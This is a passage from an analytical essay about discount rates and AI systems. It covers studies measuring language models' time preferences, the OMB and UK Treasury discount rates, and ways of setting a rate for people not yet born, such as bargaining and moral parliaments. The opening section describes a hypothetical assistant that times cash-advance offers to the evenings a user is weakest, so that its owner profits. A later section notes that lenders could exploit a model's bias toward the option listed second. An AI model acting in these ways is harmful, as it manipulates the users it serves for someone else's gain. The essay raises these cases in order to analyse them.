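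The assistant would be exploiting her if its owner earned the £5 and it offered the advance on the evenings when she was most likely to give in. Her consent on those evenings would be weak evidence that the service was good for her, particularly if she would have turned it off at any other time. A useful test is whether she would still approve if she knew how the assistant chose when to offer the advance and who made money from it. Even a language model that followed her discount rate perfectly could exploit her in this way.

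### Many loyal assistants and one resource

Even when each assistant serves its own user well, the group can do badly. Suppose ten people share a pool of water that must last two years, and all have logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.9. If each had a separate tenth of the pool, they would save 47% of the water for the second year. But suppose their assistants can draw as much as they like in the first year, and the rest is shared equally in the second. An assistant that saves a litre then gets only a tenth of it back for its own user, so it has less reason to save.

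With n assistants and a discount factor of β, the fraction of the water left for the second year is β/(n + β). For ten assistants, that is 8%. The group behaves exactly like one person with a discount factor of β/n, or 0.09. So ten patient people, each with a loyal assistant, end up with the water policy of an extremely impatient person, which none of them wants.

Tomašev and colleagues warn more generally that selfish agents may serve their own interests at the group's expense. The technical standards that let AI agents do business with each other don't yet solve this problem. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), they cover whether an agent can reach a resource, can pay and is trustworthy, but not who gets a resource that many agents want.

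Separate water accounts would remove the problem, because each assistant would then save for its own user. But an aquifer that refills slowly, or an atmosphere that can absorb only so much carbon dioxide, needs a limit on total use before anyone can divide it into accounts. People can then trade their shares at their own discount rates, but the limit determines how much is left for later, so setting it requires a common rate.

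## The time preferences language models already show

Suppose one of the town's residents asks a chatbot whether to take £10,000 from a former employer now or £13,000 in five years. She doesn't say how much she minds waiting. The two offers are equally good at a discount rate of about 5.2% a year, so a firm answer assumes that her rate is above or below that figure. If neither she nor the company behind the chatbot chose a rate, the answer depends on whatever rate the model's training produced.

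Researchers have been measuring these default rates since 2023, mostly by giving language models the same choices between sooner and later sums that they give people. The results so far conflict even on whether models are more or less patient than people.

### Impatient early models

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told each model to answer as a survey participant and choose between 1,000 units of an imaginary currency in a month and a larger amount later. The extra wait ranged from one month to three years and earned interest of 5% to 200% a year.

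GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 16% of the time. GPT-3.5 was no more willing to wait at 200% interest than at 5%, so no discount rate can describe its choices. GPT-4 did respond to interest, but when the questions were in dollars its discount rate was 119% a year, compared with 4% to 30% in similar studies of people. Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before it answered raised its share of later choices to 34.5%, closer to human behaviour but still impatient.

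The answers also depended on the language of the question. Across 22 languages, GPT-4 chose the later option between 4.9% of the time (in Russian) and 29% (in Malay). It was somewhat more patient in languages that don't require a future tense. Keith Chen had reported the same pattern in people, though GPT-4 may simply have learned it from what speakers of different languages write about money.

*LLM economicus?* (2024) reached a similar result with 217 choices involving sums of up to $1,000 and delays of up to 50 years. All the models it tested discounted more steeply than people do.

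### Lower rates in later models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) used GPT-4o's choices to plot how a reward's value falls as the delay grows. A hyperbola fitted the plot closely, while an exponential curve fitted it badly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size.

They took this to mean that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of the discount curve alone doesn't show that. If the weight after t years is 1/(1 + kt) and k is 2, only 5% is left after ten years, whereas exponential discounting at 5% a year leaves 61%. The shape does imply a tendency to reverse plans, as the AI that averaged two people's discount functions did. The researchers also left out models whose choices produced no consistent curve, so the study can't show how common such models are.

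In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how far a prompt can shift a model's patience by comparing each model's choices under a prompt that favoured the future with its choices under one that favoured the present. Models that reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future. But they only partly adapted their choices to people of different identities and from different places.

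*EconEvals* (2025) comes closest to the resident's question, because its researchers told each model that it was choosing for a user. Each model chose between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers asked each question 20 times, swapped the order of the options half the time, and calculated the yearly rate that best fitted the answers. A later version covers 16 models, the newest from November 2025. The table shows some of them, with what £1,000 received in thirty years would be worth today at each rate.

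| Model | Yearly discount rate | Value today of £1,000 in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | £320 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | £230 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | £198 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | £130 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | £34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | £33 |

If we take the models' rates at face value, GPT-5 would advise the resident to wait for the £13,000, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview would advise taking the £10,000. The test could not have detected a rate above 20%. A model as impatient as GPT-4 was in 2023 would have scored close to that limit, but none did. No people answered the same questions. All 16 models would be near the top of the Global Preference Survey's scale.

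### Different answers from the same model

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models a standard 27-question test of impatience. The test estimates k, a hyperbolic discount rate per day of delay. Ordinary people score about 0.013. Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 0.0025, while the larger Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model all scored 0.0016.

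In their summary, Rios-Sialer and colleagues say the models discount 3 to 8 times less steeply than people do. The lower end comes from telling Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin user. Without that instruction, the range is 5 to 8 times.

A second method gave very different results. For each of the 27 questions, the researchers varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model switched between the two. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 questions, with a median k of 0.018, about seven times its score on the standard test and higher than the human figure. When it had to reason first, it switched on only 10. On one of the other 17, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, saying that the money would be available for immediate needs.

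The written reasoning did not always match the choice. In one case, Qwen3-4B, again answering as a heroin user, chose $47 now over $924 in 160 days. It switched to the later sum when that rose to $925, although its reasoning still argued for the $47.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode on, required less compensation for longer delays, the opposite of discounting. Qwen3-8B required more, as people do. Reasoning made models more consistent on general tests of rational choice, so the smaller model's problem seems specific to time.

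More capable models won't necessarily be free of human inconsistencies. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on classic psychology questions. The models came from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation and the one before it. Larger and newer models made fewer mistakes on questions with a correct answer, but their answers to six questions about preferences were more like people's, including in ways that economists consider irrational. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible. In *EconEvals*, however, newer models chose more consistently between sums of money.

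### Choices with a deadline

A choice about time can have a right answer if the person has a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. In most of the questions, they stated the date by which the outcome mattered. If that date was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time.

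Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always took the $20,000 in these cases. A 2025 version of Qwen3-4B did so only half the time, because it nearly always picked whichever option came first. The original Qwen3-4B did so 24% of the time, which is worse than chance. Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a model reasoned about the deadline. The smaller Claude models seem to have followed a simple rule of taking the early sum for any deadline under ten years, and the rule failed for longer deadlines.

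When the researchers gave no deadline, the order of the options had a large effect on some of the better models too.

| Model | Chose the later sum when it came second | Chose the later sum when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |

Anyone with a discount rate below about 17% a year should prefer even the smallest of the later sums. A model with any of the discount rates in *EconEvals* would always take the later sum, wherever it appeared in the list. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead mostly picked whichever option was listed second.

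### Adjusting patience inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for where the 2025 version of Qwen3-4B forms its choice between sooner and later. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers copied numbers from one run of the model into another and recorded which ones changed the choice. The numbers that mattered most were in the upper half of the stack. There, the model arranged time spans in order, from seconds to centuries. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, it reduced this ordering to a choice between sooner and later.

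The researchers then found the change in these numbers that separates short-term from long-term answers, and added it while the model was running. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term answer rose by a factor of 3.4, which would turn an even chance into 77%. Reversing the change made short-term answers more likely. The model's longer answers also focused less on emergencies and more on strategy, but larger changes made the writing worse.

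This is still a long way from setting a model's discount rate to 2% a year, and the researchers tried it on only one small model. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, came closer with risk aversion. They fine-tuned an open model towards preset levels, and its choices closely matched the targets. The same approach might work for discount rates.

### Why the results conflict

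Some of the disagreement comes from which people are in the comparison. The table converts three sets of results into the amount that would make up for receiving $100 six months late.

| Test | Model | Sum the model needs | Sum people need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh, in dollars | GPT-4 | $148 | $102 to $114 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, standard test | Qwen3-4B | $146 | $337 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, standard test | Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | $129 | $337 |
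| *EconEvals* | 16 models | $102 to $106 | Not tested |

GPT-4 and Qwen3-4B needed almost the same sum to wait, but GPT-4 counts as less patient than people and Qwen3-4B as more patient because they were compared with different human figures. Those figures differ by a factor of about three, probably in part because the 27-question test offers small immediate sums, such as $14 or $54, and people discount small sums more steeply than large ones.

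Discount rates also change between versions of a model. GPT-5's rate is a small fraction of GPT-4's, although the two tests were different. But newer models aren't always more patient. On the same test, Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 11.4% to 6.9% between versions 3.5 and 4, while Gemini's rose from 5.4% to 11.3% between 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro Preview. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, whose rates could be different.

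The instructions also differ, since Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to imitate a survey participant, whereas the *EconEvals* prompt asked for a decision on a user's behalf. A sensible adviser would consider what the user could earn by investing the $100, so a rate of 4% or 5% may reflect little more than an assumed interest rate.

Finally, the money is always imaginary. Researchers can't check a language model's answers with real payments, as they can with people's, because a model has nothing to spend money on.

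### Whether a model can have a time preference

These tests may not measure a preference at all. We can learn something about a person from her choice between $100 now and $150 next year because she expects to spend the money and live through the wait. A language model has no rent to pay and no old age to save for. When Goli and Singh first put their questions to the GPT models, the models sometimes replied that an AI has no preferences. Goli and Singh then wrote a reply into the conversation in which the model agreed to take part. Their results describe how GPT-4 plays the part of a survey participant, which is different from wanting money soon.

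Pure time preference therefore doesn't apply to a model unless it has wellbeing of its own, and choices about money wouldn't reveal that. But a model can still have a time preference in the sense that matters to the resident. If it regularly turns down later sums on behalf of users, it acts as though the future counts for less, as an AI that releases the reservoir's water does.

This is useful only if the pattern is stable. Buchanan and Foster tested whether twelve models had stable attitudes to risk. All twelve were averse to risk and ranked investments consistently. But moving an option within the list could change how highly a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the other two. These shifts affected the final choice only when two options were nearly equal.

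By this standard, most of the models in *EconEvals* have a time preference, at least for money. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices between $20,000 and the later sums don't qualify, because they reflect a habit of picking the second option rather than an attitude to time.

Even the stable rates are weak evidence about δ. A model that waits for $104 next year could consider a flood in 2100 unimportant, or just as important as one tomorrow. To learn how a model weighs later wellbeing, researchers would have to ask about harm to people at different dates, as Cropper and colleagues did in their surveys about saving lives.

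### One default for many people

People in the same town differ widely in patience, but a model tends to give them all the same rate. *EconEvals* repeated its test on six models with 36 different names for the user. Differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation in the rates, and the user's name had no significant effect. Ignoring a name is reasonable, since it is almost no evidence of how patient someone is. But a user who says nothing about her patience will get the model's rate instead of her own.

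If a thousand residents each misjudge how much to save, some will save too much and others too little, and many of the errors will cancel out in the town's total savings. If they all follow the same model's advice, their errors will tend to go in the same direction. An update can also change everyone's advice at once. Even if her own preferences stayed the same, a user who moved from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro Preview would have gone from a model whose discount rate makes £1,000 in thirty years worth £198 today to one whose rate makes it worth £34.

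Adapting to the user's background may not help much. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models how much money a user should accept for a one-hour delay to an appointment, changing only the user's country. This measures the price of an hour's wait rather than a discount rate, but it shows how models respond to knowing where someone lives. The average was $12.20 for European countries and $7.50 for African ones. In two models, average income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries. The patience scores that Rieger and colleagues compiled from studies of people explained less than 30% in every model.

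Paying more to save an hour where wages are higher is defensible, since a delay can cost someone an hour's pay. But an assistant that adapted its discount rate in the same way could treat poorer users as impatient because they are poor. The town's AI might make the same mistake with its residents' bank records.

### Advice that changes with the wording

If a model's rate is unstable, a user who asks for advice twice in slightly different words could get two different answers and have no way of knowing which to trust. He and colleagues found that under two wordings of their question, Mistral-Large-3 set prices that averaged between $9 and $18, depending on the continent. Under a third wording, it set the maximum price, $25, for all 193 countries.

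If an assistant tends to pick the second option, a lender could exploit this by describing waiting for payday first and its cash advance second. Companies may also be able to sway an assistant with emotional language. Tak and colleagues found that, in questions about gambling, telling a model to feel even mild fear made it refuse every gamble.

Wording could cause the same kind of reversal for the town as averaging. An AI that read the water forecast in a new format each spring might plan to store the surplus, then release it instead, even though neither the residents nor the weather had changed. Its managers could catch some of these reversals by asking it each question several times with the options in different orders.

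A more direct solution is to tell the model what rate to use. When *EconEvals* added the user's discount rate to the prompt, the 15 models it tested made the choice that matched it between 94% and 100% of the time, even though the sums were close to the break-even point. So the resident with the £10,000 offer can get advice that fits her own rate if she knows and states it. But in the reservoir case, whoever enters the rate chooses it for the whole town.

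## Who may set the rate for others, including people not yet born

The residents could agree on every forecast about the dam and still disagree about δ. Someone has to set it, but being right about the value doesn't entitle a person to choose it. A hydrologist with excellent judgement still can't bill her neighbours for a stronger dam. Economists have defended two main views of who may decide. The first is that a government should give later people the weight its present citizens want them to have. The second is that it should protect later people even when its present citizens would not.

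### The case for present citizens

The economist Stephen Marglin defended the democratic view in 1963. He assumed as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of current members of the political community.

1. A democratic government acts for its citizens and should follow their preferences, not those of its officials.
2. Only living people are citizens.
3. Citizens have preferences about how much to do for later people.
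4. So the government should give later people as much weight as its citizens want them to have.

*Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes a stronger version, in which the government discounts future events as individuals do in private. Marglin rejected that step because people may want to do more for the future together than any of them would alone. Suppose each of 1,000 residents values a pound for later residents at 1p of her own money, and a pound set aside now will grow to £3. If one resident sets aside £1 alone, later residents get £3, which is worth only 3p to her, so she keeps the pound. If all 1,000 do it, later residents get £3,000, which is worth £30 to each of them. All of them would therefore vote for a tax of £1 each, even though none would set aside the pound voluntarily.

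The first premise needs a limit. A town's residents have no right to empty their sewage into the river above the next town, no matter how many of them vote for it, and people born later are in a similar position to the people downstream. The Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, makes the related point that people's preference for consuming sooner themselves is little reason to discount benefits to someone not yet born.

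The second premise has a gap even for people alive today. A five-year-old is a citizen and may be alive when the dam fails in eighty years, but she has no vote. Adults vote partly on her behalf, and a defender of the democratic view can add that any other arrangement gives power to someone unelected. Nordhaus made much the same complaint about Stern.

### Government as trustee

Arthur Pigou gave the classic statement of the other view in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), where he calls government the "trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens" (quoted in Stafforini's online collection). The argument for this view has more steps than the democratic one.

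1. Later people's wellbeing matters as much as ours.
2. People now living will do too little for them, partly because they discount irrationally and partly because they prefer themselves to their descendants.
3. Later people can't vote, bargain or sue.
4. Government can protect them.
5. So it should, even if its present citizens would choose otherwise.

Someone who accepts special ties to nearby generations will reject the first premise as it stands, though a weaker version still supports some protection. The fourth premise is also doubtful, because ministers who face an election within five years may be more impatient than the voters they are supposed to correct, and later people can't remove a trustee who serves them badly.

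A trustee can also invoke the unborn to justify mistreating the living. Collard (1996), in *Pigou and Future Generations*, notes that Pigou connected his argument to the controversies of his day about eugenics and conservation. Eugenicists claimed to be acting for later generations when they had people sterilised. So a trustee needs limits on what it may do to current residents, whatever discount rate it uses.

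Pigou thought the state should protect the future "in some degree", by legislation if necessary. Legislation needs a majority, so his trustee and Marglin's democrat could both leave the decision to parliament. But if a member's constituents were impatient, Marglin would want her to vote as they wished, while Pigou would want her to vote for the stronger dam even if she might lose her seat.

### American rates since 2003

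Governments have handled this by setting official discount rates. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. Its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, told them to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%. According to the Mercatus Center, the 3% represents the rate at which society would trade consumption now for consumption later, and the 7% represents the return on private investment that a policy might displace.

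The two rates can lead to opposite conclusions. A rule that costs $200 now and brings $1,000 of benefits in thirty years passes at 3%, where the benefits are worth $407 today, and fails at 7%, where they are worth $122. Officials then have to decide which figure to use.

In November 2023 OMB replaced the 3% rate with 2% and dropped the 7% rate. To get the new rate, OMB (2023) took the average return on government bonds over thirty years, which was 1.7% after inflation, and added 0.3 percentage points to switch from one measure of inflation to another. Few voters can have had a view on that adjustment, which alone lowered the present value of $1,000 received in thirty years from $600 to $549.

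OMB's rate fell to 2% because bond returns had fallen since 2003, not because OMB had become more generous to later people. Its method was essentially the same. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* objected that choosing a rate is an ethical decision, and that drawing a number from a hat would be as scientific as OMB's method. The institute is a free-market group that usually opposes regulation, but many environmentalists would agree with it on this point. A government can learn from bond returns what savers accept, but not what anyone owes to people who will be born in 2100.

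The new rate didn't last long. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. President Trump signed an executive order against it at the end of that January, and OMB withdrew the 2023 circular in February and brought back the 2003 one.

A separate circular, A-94, covers federal spending programmes. In 2023 OMB set its rate at 2.0% plus a default risk premium of 1.1 percentage points, for a total of 3.1%. OMB's director revoked that version too and reinstated the one from 1992 (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The 1992 text, OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised*, uses 7%.

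| Guidance | Rate over the first 30 years | Value today of 1,000 in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| US regulations, 2003 | 3% and 7% | $407 and $122 |
| US regulations, 2023 | 2% | $549 |
| US regulations, after the 2025 reversal | 3% and 7% | $407 and $122 |
| UK, before October 2026 | 3.5% | £350 |
| UK, from October 2026 | 3% | £407 |

### Britain's new rate

Britain moved in the other direction in September 2026, when the Treasury announced that it would cut its rate from 3.5% to 3% to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing", as Parashuraman reported for Reuters. The change took effect in the official guidance on 28 October, the day of the budget. *Treasury updates 25-year-old investment rule following University of York review* (University of York, 2026) adds that ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations from Freeman and Groom's review in full and five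 in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review* traces the pressure for change to complaints that the old rate "unfairly undermines" large schemes whose benefits come late. These complaints were raised during a wider review of whether the rules were fair to places outside London and the south-east, and had little to do with people not yet born. Later generations may still gain from the lower rate, but so will people who vote today in Plymouth and Port Talbot.

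The British government has adopted a rate of 3%, almost the same as the 3.1% that a new US administration abandoned. Economists in the two countries had looked at similar evidence. Freeman and Groom reached 3% by adding 1 point for risk to a risk-free rate of 2%, while OMB's 2023 figure for spending programmes was 2.0% plus 1.1 points.

According to HM Treasury, the rate in the old British schedule fell to 3% after year 30 and to 2.5% after year 75. Freeman and Groom recommended 2.5% and then 2.25% for those periods. Under the old schedule, £1,000 in a century was worth £49 today, and under theirs it would be worth £75. They also proposed a much lower schedule, starting at 1.5%, for projects that pay off mainly in disasters, such as preparing for pandemics. Under that schedule the same £1,000 would be worth £337, so a department would have a strong reason to describe its project as disaster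 protection. Freeman and Groom would let it use the lower schedule only with the Treasury's permission.

### People who can't vote

Both governments consulted widely before changing their rates, but people not yet born could not take part. OMB took public comments, while Freeman and Groom surveyed stakeholders and met academics and officials who use the guidance. Broughel (2023), an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, repeats Stern's point that market interest rates leave out future generations. Broughel adds that they also leave out young children, and calls OMB's decision to exclude both groups arbitrary.

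Nobody knows how patient these people will be, but this matters less than one might think. If the dam fails in 2126, a resident's patience will not affect whether she loses her house. Her discount rate would matter for choices within her lifetime, such as whether to receive money from the town's fund at 30 or at 60. It is harder to guess what she will want from the valley, and by then the town may get its water some other way.

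Even with perfect foresight, the town couldn't simply count future people's votes. Ten later generations of the same size would outvote current residents ten to one, and all of them would gain if current residents paid for everything. Derek Parfit made another difficulty famous. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so some of the people a representative would speak for will exist only if the council chooses one plan over another.

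Several countries have appointed officials to speak for later generations. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001, with the power to comment on bills and to ask for time to do so. When the commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament didn't appoint a successor. Hungary created a similar post in 2008 and merged it into the general ombudsman's office a few years later. Current politicians can abolish these offices, and they have the most reason to do so when an office obstructs their plans.

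Wales has had a future generations commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can review what public bodies do and make recommendations that those bodies must answer publicly, but can't overrule them. In 2019 the first minister rejected a motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed and a planning inspector had supported. He gave the cost and the environmental damage as separate reasons, so it's unclear whether the road would have gone ahead without the commissioner.

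A Japanese experiment provides better evidence because it had a control group. Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and their colleagues had groups of three players divide money, knowing that taking more would leave less for the next group. In some groups, one player had to speak for the people who would play later. Of the groups with such a player, 60% chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of those without one. Saijo and others then tried the idea in the town of Yahaba, where some residents took part in planning as if they were living in 2060. But the stakes in the laboratory were small, and residents acting as people from 2060 don't have to pay 2026 water bills in that role.

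Citizens' assemblies bring together ordinary people, chosen largely at random, who hear evidence and then make recommendations. In Ireland's assembly in 2017, 80% of members said they would pay more tax on activities that emit a lot of carbon, and in 2020 parliament passed a law that raises the country's existing carbon tax every year until 2030. France's climate convention made 149 proposals in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the law that followed left out or weakened many of them. Assemblies seem to be a good way to find out what people will accept once they have thought about an issue. But governments may not act on the results, and the members don't include anyone from future generations.

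### Following an official rate

An AI that works for an English council may already have a rate to follow. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), last updated in October 2026, notes that many English councils require appraisals to use its methods. Those methods would set the rate, but councillors would still make the decision, because the guidance exists to inform them. They may choose to strengthen a dam even if the work fails the test at 3%.

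An official discount rate is easy to revise, and software can spread the revision widely. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that, after the executive order, the US Environmental Protection Agency told its staff to use a different rate in COBRA, its program for estimating the health benefits of cleaner air, and removed a link to the guidance behind the 2% figure. If thousands of councils ran their planning through AI systems that followed the official rate, one change could alter all their plans, and anyone who wanted to influence those plans would need to lobby only one office.

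This procedure still has the clearest line of responsibility. Residents know which minister to blame and can vote against the government that appointed her. The procedure is less helpful where there is no official rate, as with most of what people ask an AI to do.

### Asking the public

The town could have its AI consult residents directly every few years, which would make the result easy to revise. But in Frederick's surveys about saving lives, people's answers depended heavily on the question. Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the wording, without falsifying any responses.

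An AI adds a further risk if it writes the questions, conducts the interviews and summarises the replies. Residents could check part of its work by having a second organisation question a sample of people in its own words. Organised groups have long been able to flood open consultations with responses, and doing so is now very cheap. A random sample protects against this.

### Bargaining and the moral parliament

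The AI could instead look for a deal between people with different views. Suppose the council faces two decisions, whether to strengthen the dam and whether to release extra water this summer. The table gives each side's score for every combination.

| Decision | Patient side | Impatient side |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Strengthen the dam only | 10 | −2 |
| Release the water only | −2 | 10 |
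| Both | 8 | 8 |

The standard bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the option with the largest product of the sides' gains, each measured against what happens if they don't agree. If the fallback is to do neither, the solution is to do both, with a product of 8 × 8 = 64. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have examined this method as a way of acting under moral uncertainty. One attraction is that the units each side uses don't affect the result. If the impatient side multiplied all its scores by ten, every product would be ten times larger and the same option would win. Under a weighted sum, the same rescaling would increase that side's influence.

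But the fallback matters a great deal. If the water will be released unless both sides agree otherwise, the impatient side already has 10 and won't accept 8, and the dam stays as it is. So anyone who can set the fallback before the bargaining starts can largely decide the outcome.

Majority voting has a similar effect. If the impatient side has 70 of the council's 100 votes, it can release the water, refuse to pay for the dam and keep its 10. The moral parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009, addresses this by having delegates negotiate as though each vote would end in a lottery, with every option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its support, or to the probability that it is correct.

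Without a deal, the dam would then have a 30% chance and the release a 70% chance. The patient side could expect 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, and the impatient side 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4. Doing both gives each side 8, so even the majority has a reason to agree.

The parliament can also give seats to the view that later people count equally, which is the closest people not yet born can come to having delegates. The number of seats would then be as contentious as δ was. With 5% of the seats, that view's supporters could expect little influence unless they cared intensely about a few decisions and traded away their votes on the rest.

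Revising a bargain can be unfair in a way that revising an official rate is not, because one side may already have received its half. The extra water leaves the reservoir this summer, but strengthening the dam will take years. If the council reopens the question next spring, the impatient side will have had its water and the patient side may never get its stronger dam. An AI could reduce this risk by putting the money for the dam in a protected account before releasing the water.

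### Showing the choice at several rates

The AI could also decline to choose a rate and instead show people how the decision depends on it. If strengthening the dam costs £20 million and prevents £100 million of damage in a hundred years, it is worth doing at any discount rate below about 1.6%. A councillor can use that figure without knowing her own δ, by asking whether she thinks the damage should count for at least a fifth as much as the same damage today.

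Freeman and Groom recommend that British appraisals use one rate for each combination of risk and date, rather than show results at several rates. One rate keeps decisions consistent, since otherwise a council could approve an expensive dam at 1% in the spring and reject a better one at 4% in the autumn. They would therefore drop the existing practice of testing very long projects with δ at both 0% and 0.5%. For projects that span generations, they would instead publish the undiscounted costs and benefits in each period, so that people can debate fairness separately.

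That argument works well for a Treasury that compares thousands of projects and has the authority to set a rate. An AI without that authority can instead publish the undiscounted figures together with the break-even rate, and the council can record the rates its decisions imply and check them against one another.

People can manipulate this procedure too, by choosing which rates to display. Readers tend to favour the middle of any range, so a table with columns for 1%, 2% and 3% can lead to a different decision from one with 3%, 5% and 7%. Showing only the break-even rate avoids that, although someone still has to make the £100 million estimate.

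Any of these procedures lets people change the rate later, but they can't always undo a decision they have already made with it. If the town drains its wetland based on a 5% rate and adopts 1% a decade later, the wetland is still gone. Freeman and Groom think discounting handles such cases badly and prefer methods that put a value on keeping an option open. An AI could apply a simple form of this by sending irreversible decisions to the council, even when it has permission to decide routine ones itself. But waiting can also lead to irreversible damage, for example if a cracked dam fails while the council deliberates.

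### Developers' published principles

AI developers have published general principles on disagreement and long-term interests, but these leave the rate mostly open. OpenAI's 2018 charter states that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" but doesn't specify how much of that duty is to people not yet born. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to pursue an agenda of their own and to give fair accounts of the main positions on contested moral and political questions. For the reservoir, that suggests showing residents the choice.

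The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more weight on compromise. Anthropic wants Claude to favour conduct that people with very different values could accept, which is closer to the bargaining approach. It also wants Claude to consider a user's long-term wellbeing as well as her immediate wishes, and how severe and reversible a harm would be. The main considerations the constitution lists don't include when a harm would occur. A neutralist could find some support in that omission, but it is much weaker than an instruction to set δ to zero.

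Both companies let the organisation that deploys a model give it instructions within limits. A council could tell its AI to use a rate of 3%, or to publish break-even rates and leave the decision to a vote. If the council does neither, the model will use whatever rate its training produced, and another company's model may use a different one.
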